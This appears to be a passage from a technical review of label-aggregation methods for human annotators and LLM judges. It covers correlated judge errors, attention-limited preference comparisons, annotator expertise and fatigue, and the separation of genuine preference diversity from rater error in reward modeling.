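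The effective number matters more when researchers use the votes to compare two systems. Hossain and colleagues had the ten small judges vote on samples of 100 pairs. One system looked significantly better in 79% of the samples when they treated each sample's 1,000 votes as independent, but in 52% when they counted each pair once.

### Modeling the dependence

One fix is to sort annotators into groups. Each group has a hidden shared answer, and its members depart from that answer independently. This requires having enough groups and knowing or inferring who belongs to each. In the copying example, B and C would form one group, leaving two independent sources, which is too few to estimate anyone's accuracy.

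Which company made a language model is a poor guide to which other models share its errors. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs of models from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The three most similar pairs were all from different companies.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, instead allow every pair of judges to be related. They borrow a model from the physics of magnets. If x_j is 1 when judge j says yes and 0 otherwise, the probability of a set of votes on an item of class y is

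$$P(x\mid y)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)}x_j+\sum_{j<k}W_{jk}^{(y)}x_jx_k\Big)$$

The number h_j describes judge j's tendency to say yes. A positive W_jk makes judges j and k say yes together more often than their separate tendencies imply. If every W_jk is zero, the model reduces to the Dawid–Skene model for yes/no questions.

If the W values are the same in both classes, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but estimating its weights correctly requires accounting for the dependence. If they differ, the pattern of agreement also provides evidence about the class. For example, suppose 100 judges check comments for abuse. On harmless comments, each judge independently says no 70% of the time. On abusive comments, about 90 judges say yes three-quarters of the time, and about 90 say no the rest of the time. Each judge is therefore right 70% of the time in both classes. If 90 judges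 say no, a model that assumes independence gives a probability of almost 1 that the comment is harmless. But harmless comments get about 70 no votes and almost never 90, so the comment is almost certainly abusive. The independent model misclassifies a quarter of all abusive comments, and adding judges doesn't change that. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove a general result of this kind.

They tested the model with six language models as judges, fitting it without correct answers:

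| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Same dependence in both classes | Different dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer the question? | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Kohli argues that no weighting scheme can overcome shared errors, because nine judges provide only about two votes' worth of information. Balasubramanian and colleagues' gains of seven or eight points over weighted voting suggest this is too pessimistic. Kohli mostly tested methods that ignore dependence between judges. One method that used the correlations closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one dataset but did worse than majority voting on another. But Balasubramanian and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the best single judge, which was hard to beat in Kohli's tests.

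Models that allow dependence between judges need more data because they have more parameters. With six judges, a model that assumes conditional independence has 13 parameters, one with the same dependence in every class has 28, and one with separate dependence for each class has 43. Balasubramanian and colleagues used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. Their theorem also assumes that the parameters are known, and they leave open the question of when the fitting procedure recovers them.

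Researchers can use a trusted sample to help decide whether such a model is worthwhile. Hossain and colleagues used 100 items with human labels to choose among majority voting and three alternatives, two of them designed for shared errors. With this procedure, they selected majority voting on all eight factuality datasets they tried.

### Comparisons that are hard for everyone

Raters who compare two answers can all overlook the same flaw, even if they never influence one another. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary from one comparison to the next. For comparison z, the log odds of choosing the first option are

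$$\eta_z+\beta_z\,\Delta_z$$

Here Δ_z is the score difference a careful rater would see, β_z is the attention raters give that difference, and η_z is a pull toward one option for another reason, such as its fluency or its position on the screen.

Suppose one chatbot answer is correct and the other contains a subtle error that makes it 4 points worse. If attention is only 0.1, the log odds are 0.4 and raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model would give the two answers nearly equal scores. If the flawed answer also reads more smoothly, with a pull of 1, the log odds become −0.6 and only 35% choose the correct answer. A rater who checks the facts would then disagree with most of the others and look unreliable. Xing's argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't measure how often raters miss the same flaw.

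Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even if every majority is right. Take three answers with true scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The difference between B and C is easy to see, while A's advantages are subtle:

| Comparison | How often raters pick the better answer |
|---|---|
| A against B | 60% |
| A against C | 60% |
| B against C | 88% |

If each pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, so it ranks B first. B's easy wins over C require a large gap between their scores, but A's narrow win over C requires A to score only slightly above C, and no three scores can match all the percentages.

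A coefficient for each rater doesn't fix this, because it multiplies all of that rater's score differences by the same number. A coefficient for each pair is too flexible, because the choices depend only on the product of attention and score difference. Any scores that put the majority's choice ahead in every pair would fit perfectly. If the pulls η can also vary freely, any scores at all will fit.

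Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose two options have scores that differ by 1, and we want to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Under Xing's bound, this takes at least 4 labels when attention is 1 and at least 325 when it is 0.1.

Xing looked for signs of this in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes and found slightly more circular preferences than chance would produce under any single set of scores. This excess could also come from combining votes by different people on different questions.

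Raters differed widely in a second dataset, where 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle in 31,854 trials. The equivalent of the scaled model's coefficient ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across raters, a factor of six. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response times can provide information about the size of a difference that a single choice doesn't. It's less clear that response times would reveal a hidden flaw, because a rater who never notices a factual error may have no reason to slow down.

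### Specialists and tired annotators

Reliability can also depend on the subject. Suppose three annotators label equal numbers of questions on medicine, law and engineering. Each is right 95% of the time in their own field and 55% in the other two. They have the same average accuracy, 68%, so a model with one accuracy per person gives them equal weights. The resulting majority vote is right 77% of the time, while the specialist's label alone would be right 95% of the time.

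The model also underestimates these annotators' accuracy. They rarely know the same things, so they agree less often than three people who are right 68% of the time on every question. The three-annotator formula therefore estimates their accuracy at 63%.

*The Expertise Problem* (2022) describes this problem for raters who train robots. Letting reliability vary with the situation, as ILEED and Pavel Czempin's method do, can help a lot in such cases. This is how ILEED combined the strengths of narrow specialists.

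Changes over time cause similar errors. An annotator might be right 95% of the time in the first half of a session and 65% in the second, when tired. The average is 80%, which gives every label a weight of 1.39. The correct weights would be 2.94 in the first half and 0.62 in the second. If a steady annotator who is right 75% of the time contradicts the tired one late in the session, the model chooses the tired annotator's label, although the steady one is more likely to be right. For someone who improves with practice, the model gives the early labels too much weight.

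Fatigue can also produce agreement that looks like shared knowledge. If several such annotators label the same items in the same order, they are all accurate on the early items and inaccurate on the late ones. They then agree 72.5% of the time, compared with 68% for annotators with a constant accuracy of 80%, and the three-annotator formula overestimates their accuracy as 84%. Items that are hard for everyone have the same effect, so differences in difficulty violate conditional independence even if nobody copies. Showing the items to each person in a different random order prevents the overestimate from fatigue but not the one from difficult items, and each annotator still gets a single average weight.

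In preference-based training, a rater's reliability can also seem to change because the robot does, as it did with Chhan and colleagues' hopping robot.

Reliability can be estimated separately for each subject and period, but each estimate then rests on fewer labels. For an annotator who is right 80% of the time and has labeled 150 items with known answers, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points. If those items are divided equally among three subjects, the standard error for each subject is 5.7 points, and splitting each subject into an early and a late half raises it to 8.0. The estimates are even less precise without known answers. A prior that pulls each estimate toward the person's overall accuracy would help, much as the hierarchical models pull annotators toward the rest of the crowd. But half of the players in Phrase Detectives gave 13 labels or fewer, which would leave about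 two at most for each of the six combinations of subject and period.

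## What happens when raters want different things?

All the methods so far assume that each item has one correct label, or that all raters share one set of scores. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, notes that such models attribute disagreement to unreliable annotators. For preferences, this can be wrong, because careful raters can disagree when they want different things.

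Suppose five raters compare pairs of equally good chatbot answers, one short and one long. Three raters prefer short answers and two prefer long ones, and each picks the answer they prefer 90% of the time. Two raters with the same taste then agree on 82% of the pairs, and two with different tastes agree on 18%. The one-coin model fits these rates exactly if the three who prefer short answers have an accuracy of 90% and the other two have an accuracy of 10%. Swapping the two accuracies fits equally well, but the usual assumption that the average accuracy is above 50% rules that out.

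With an accuracy of 10%, the two raters count as adversarial, so the model reverses their votes. When all five raters vote according to their taste, the three votes for the short answer multiply its odds by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, and the two reversed votes multiply them by another 81. The resulting odds are 59,049 to 1 for the short answer, although the raters are split 3 to 2. The more consistently the two raters choose long answers, the higher the model's odds for short ones. A model that doesn't allow negative reliability, such as MACE or REALM, would ignore the two raters and give odds of 729 to 1.

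Comparison models have the same problem. Shejole and colleagues describe Crowd-BT as a mixture of two Bradley–Terry models, one with the shared reward and one with its negative. It can therefore represent only the shared standard and its exact opposite. A rater who dislikes factual errors as much as everyone else does, but likes long answers more, fits neither.

A rater with minority preferences can also look like a spammer. Suppose half the pairs differ in length and the other half in correctness, and all five raters pick the correct answer 90% of the time. The two who like long answers agree with the other three on 82% of the correctness pairs and 18% of the length pairs, or 50% overall. The one-coin model estimates their accuracy at 50% and gives their votes no weight, even on the factual questions they answer well.

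### Why raters disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets on which Huang and colleagues tested RGPO. They looked for pairs on which raters preferred different responses, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. This left 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of these pairs and noted likely reasons for the disagreement, often more than one per pair:

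| Likely reason | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| length | 38% | 44% |
| format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from personal preferences rather than rater error. But the reasons given for the disagreements are the researchers' own interpretations. Two responses may differ in length even if the raters disagreed about them for another reason. Raters also never judged the same pair twice, which would have shown how stable their choices were.

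Some of the MultiPref raters with low reliability estimates from RE-PO or RGPO may simply prefer shorter answers than most people do.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models favored one response about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even if the models were trained on every individual label instead of the majority label.

### Telling a dissenter from a careless or hostile rater

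When comparisons are anonymous, it is often impossible to tell what a disagreement means. In a large crowd with the same mix of tastes as the five raters, 58% of the choices favor the short answer. The result would be the same if everyone picked the short answer 58% of the time, or if 16% of people always picked it and the other 84% had no preference and chose at random with equal odds. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no amount of anonymous forced-choice data can distinguish such cases.

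They also prove that two changes to the questions are enough. The first is to ask the same person twice. In the divided crowd, people change their answer 18% of the time, while two different people disagree 49% of the time. If everyone has the same slight leaning, both figures are 49%. The gap between the two rates measures how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. The second change is to let people say that they have no preference, which reveals the 84%.

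Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on synthetic data, with up to 64 repeated questions for each pair of options. Their guarantee would require about 9,000 questions per pair in the same setting. A real project would have to combine many similar pairs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

Repeated questions can't separate a dissenter from a hostile rater, because both are consistent. Gold items can, if their answers are matters of fact. The table compares three raters, assuming that the hostile one reverses the majority's standards 90% of the time:

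| Rater | Repeats the same choice | Picks the factually correct answer | Picks the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| hostile | 82% | 10% | 90% |
| likes long answers | 82% | 90% | 90% |

A test that requires at least eight correct answers on ten factual gold items would pass 93% of raters like the one in the last row, about 5% of those who guess, and almost none of the hostile ones. But if the "correct" answer to a gold item is only what most people prefer, the test excludes raters for disagreeing with the majority.

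Studies that repeat questions find that people are only moderately consistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If ties played no part, people with stable tastes would be this consistent if they reported those tastes correctly 80% of the time. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators judged some of the same images again after five months. Their new judgments correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier ones, compared with about 0.67 between different annotators, so part of the disagreement between annotators was lasting.

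Reversing the order of the options when repeating a question helps catch annotators who always click on the left, because they will contradict themselves. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which had annotators rate how similar two responses were, repeated questions in reversed order and also included pairs of identical responses. Annotators gave the identical pairs the top similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. This check catches people who don't read the responses, while annotators who read them but disagree with the majority can easily pass it.

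Annotators' reasons for their labels can also help distinguish error from real disagreement. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labeled 500 items on whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels. In a second round, they judged whether their own and one another's explanations supported the labels. Annotators found their own errors on 37.6% of the items, and their peers rejected labels on 51.6%. These shares are probably higher than usual because the items came from a collection chosen for disagreement. Still, by the annotators' own account, much of the apparent variation was error.

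Finally, dissenters may agree with one another. In the mixed example, the two raters that the one-coin model classifies as spammers agree on 82% of the pairs, while real spammers would agree on 50%. This suggests a shared standard, but people who share a mistake or copy from each other produce the same pattern. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) broke down the VariErr labels statistically and found that stable annotator tendencies and consistent agreement between particular annotators dominated, which it interprets as systematic human variation. A stable misunderstanding of the instructions would look the same, and the second round of VariErr suggests there were many mistakes.

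Missing labels can also be mistaken for disagreement. In one emotion dataset in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), an annotator had labeled only 184 of 1,677 passages. When the comparison covered only those 184, the annotator's measured agreement with the other two was about five times as high.

### An ordinary reward model holds an election

If nobody models the raters at all, their tastes still have to end up in a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which score the Bradley–Terry model learns. They prove that it ranks the options by their *Borda count*, named after a voting rule. With N options, this is the average share of comparisons that an option wins against the others:

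$$B(x)=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{y\neq x}P(x\succ y)$$

The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs and a model that can give each option any score.

The result can differ from what most raters want. Add a third answer to the example, a rambling version of the long one that everybody likes less than the original. Three raters now prefer short to long to rambling, two prefer long to rambling to short, and for simplicity they never make mistakes:

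| Answer | Against short | Against long | Against rambling | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| long | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 |
| rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 |

The long answer wins, even though most raters prefer the short one to either alternative. The same thing happens in Xing's example from the previous section, where easy wins over a weak option put the wrong answer first.

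This also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the three who like short answers claim to prefer the rambling answer to the long one, the long answer's count drops to 0.40 and the short answer wins.

Borda counts also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-advice chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to a low-income student and −1 point to anyone else, and one student in five has a low income. The average benefit of including it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but students would choose to leave it out in 80% of comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. But ordinary training does rank the options by their average value if people's deviations from the average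 are random and similar for every option.

One approach is to learn a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. In one test, raters judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness, and the model wasn't told which was which. Differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in the learned scores, compared with 89% and 77% when the model was trained on each half separately. A wide spread within responses can therefore reveal that a dataset mixes standards, but careless raters would widen it too. The scale of the spread is also arbitrary, since doubling every average score and every spread leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) sets the scale by adding coarse labels such as "good" and "bad".

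### Predicting each annotator separately

One alternative is to predict each annotator's answers first and combine them later. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, trained a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator and all other layers shared. They used 27,665 social-media posts that 18 annotators had labeled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. When scored against the majority label, the majority vote of the 18 predictions had an F1 score of 59.5%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on majority labels and 53.5% for 18 separate models.

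The predictions were also a better guide to which posts people would disagree about than the usual measures of a model's uncertainty. The new model beat the ordinary one on only two of six emotion-labeling tasks, where many annotators had given few labels. When Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept only annotators with more than 1,000 labels, which few crowd workers give, it won on four, though most of the margins were within the variation between runs.

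*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer choose whose predictions count. The developer specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women. The system then draws matching annotators from the dataset, and a model predicts how each would rate a new comment. Repeating the draw many times gives a verdict and shows how divided the juries are. For the five raters, such a system could report that 60% of the jury prefers the short answer, which describes them more accurately than odds of 59,049 to 1.

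Gordon and colleagues had 18 moderators of online communities design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the jury implied by a large toxicity dataset, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The researchers also predicted individual jurors' ratings with an average error of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. There is no answer key for checking whether the changed classifications are better. Choosing a jury means deciding whose views should count, and that can't be settled by estimating how reliable annotators are.

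Neither method removes bad annotators. A spammer gets an output layer like everyone else and can be drawn for a jury.

### Modeling groups and reliability together

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) extends MACE to give each item a separate true label for each group of annotators. Each annotator still has a θ, but it is measured against the true labels for their own group. If we know who belongs to which group, all five raters in the example get an accuracy of 90%. When they vote according to their taste, the odds are 729 to 1 that the first group prefers the short answer and 81 to 1 that the second prefers the long one.

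In simulations with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group, the correlation between estimated and actual competence was 0.81 with NUTMEG and 0.58 with MACE. The main limitation is the amount of data, since with five randomly chosen annotators per item, about a third of the items get no label from the minority. Ivey and colleagues found that five labels per item gave 92% accuracy for a group that made up 30% of the crowd, but that a group of 10% would need more than 15 labels per item.

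NUTMEG was tested on real data with annotators grouped by age, gender, race or education. Models trained on its labels predicted each group's politeness ratings better than models trained on majority labels, MACE labels or raw labels. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference, perhaps because views of offensive language didn't differ between these groups. If a whole group makes the same mistake, NUTMEG treats it as the correct answer for that group.

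Other methods infer the groups from the labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators by how often they agree and reports better results than majority voting or one model per annotator. *MiCRo* (2025) fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own reward function.

People don't have to belong to just one group. In LoRe, a method that *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes, each rater has a personal mix of a few shared reward functions:

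$$r_j(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{jk}\,v_k(x)$$

With a single shared function, this is the scaled model, and w_j is the rater's coefficient. Adding a second function lets the model represent differences in taste. Suppose v₁ measures correctness and v₂ measures brevity. The three raters who like short answers could have weights of (1, 1) and the other two (1, −1), while a spammer would be near (0, 0) and a hostile rater at (−1, −1). The size of the weights then reflects reliability, and their direction reflects taste. One can't tell from the comparisons which direction corresponds to correctness, so factual gold items are still needed to recognize the hostile rater.

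All of this requires several answers from each person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that comparisons of two options may not be enough to recover hidden types of raters, and calls for ternary preferences. These are rankings of three responses, which help because each contains several linked choices by one person. With single comparisons from different people, we can't tell whether those who prefer a long response to a short one are the same people who prefer a rambling response to a short one.

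Besides differing in taste and making errors, raters can use the rating scale differently. Two people may think equally well of an answer and give it a 3 and a 4. *PEBS* (2026) corrects for how each rater uses the scale. When a rater has few ratings, it pulls that rater's correction toward the crowd's average, as the hierarchical label models do.

### Some disagreement is just error

Many questions, such as what an X-ray shows, have a right answer, and a model that treats every dissenting group as correct would handle them badly. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum from objective to subjective and notes that people disagree even on simple objective tasks because of lapses in attention, unclear guidelines and administrative mistakes.

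Subjective tasks attract spam too. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, found two public datasets that still include spammers whom the datasets' creators had identified with separate quality checks. In one, 123 people judged whether chatbot conversations were safe, and 15% of them were spammers. In the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about their work, and 19% were spammers. If 15% of annotators always answer "safe" and nobody removes them, annotators will seem to disagree about a response that every honest annotator finds harmful.

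These people were hard to identify from their labels. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators by MACE's θ, by their average agreement with others and by a third score, CrowdTruth, then removed the lowest-ranked. On the work survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. On the safety data, MACE and average agreement helped slightly if they removed only the lowest 2% to 4%. Removing more than about 5% tended to eliminate honest dissenters and move the average answers away from those of the honest annotators.

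The methods failed partly because they rely on spammers answering at random. Most of the actual spammers had label patterns like everyone else's, and the rest gave nearly the same answer every time. If that answer is also the most common one, a spammer agrees with the crowd more than an honest rater with a minority view does. Gold items and other checks that don't depend on agreement are therefore especially useful for subjective tasks.

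### Two good ways around an obstacle

Models of demonstrators can rate a person as low-skilled because their style is unusual. Suppose five people steer a robot around an obstacle and never hit it. Four always pass on the right and one always on the left. The robot has four possible actions, and ILEED can model their choices only with one shared policy and an expertise level for each person.

If the policy goes right 80% of the time and left 20%, and all five people are perfect, the probability of their five choices is 0.8⁴ × 0.2 = 0.082. If the policy always goes right, four people are perfect and the fifth acts at random, that probability is 0.25. The second explanation fits three times as well, and its advantage multiplies each time the five people pass the obstacle. ILEED would therefore give the fifth person an expertise of zero in that state, ignore their actions there and never learn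 to pass on the left. Even if two of the five went left, treating both as random would fit better.

With more than 12 possible actions, the first explanation fits a single left-hander better, because someone acting at random would rarely go left every time. LEOS-IL also assumes a single best behavior. Neither Pan and colleagues nor Beliaev and colleagues tested equally successful demonstrators with deliberately different styles, so it's unclear how often this happens in practice.

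A policy can also learn several styles separately. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, separated unlabeled simulated demonstrations into distinct skills and trained a single policy to imitate all of them. Such a method could learn passing on the left as a separate behavior, but it could also learn a consistent mistake as one. For demonstrations, the equivalent of a factual gold item is often easy to get, because one can check whether the robot finished the task. If the fifth person's robot gets past the obstacle as often as everyone else's, their low estimated expertise reflects a difference in style.
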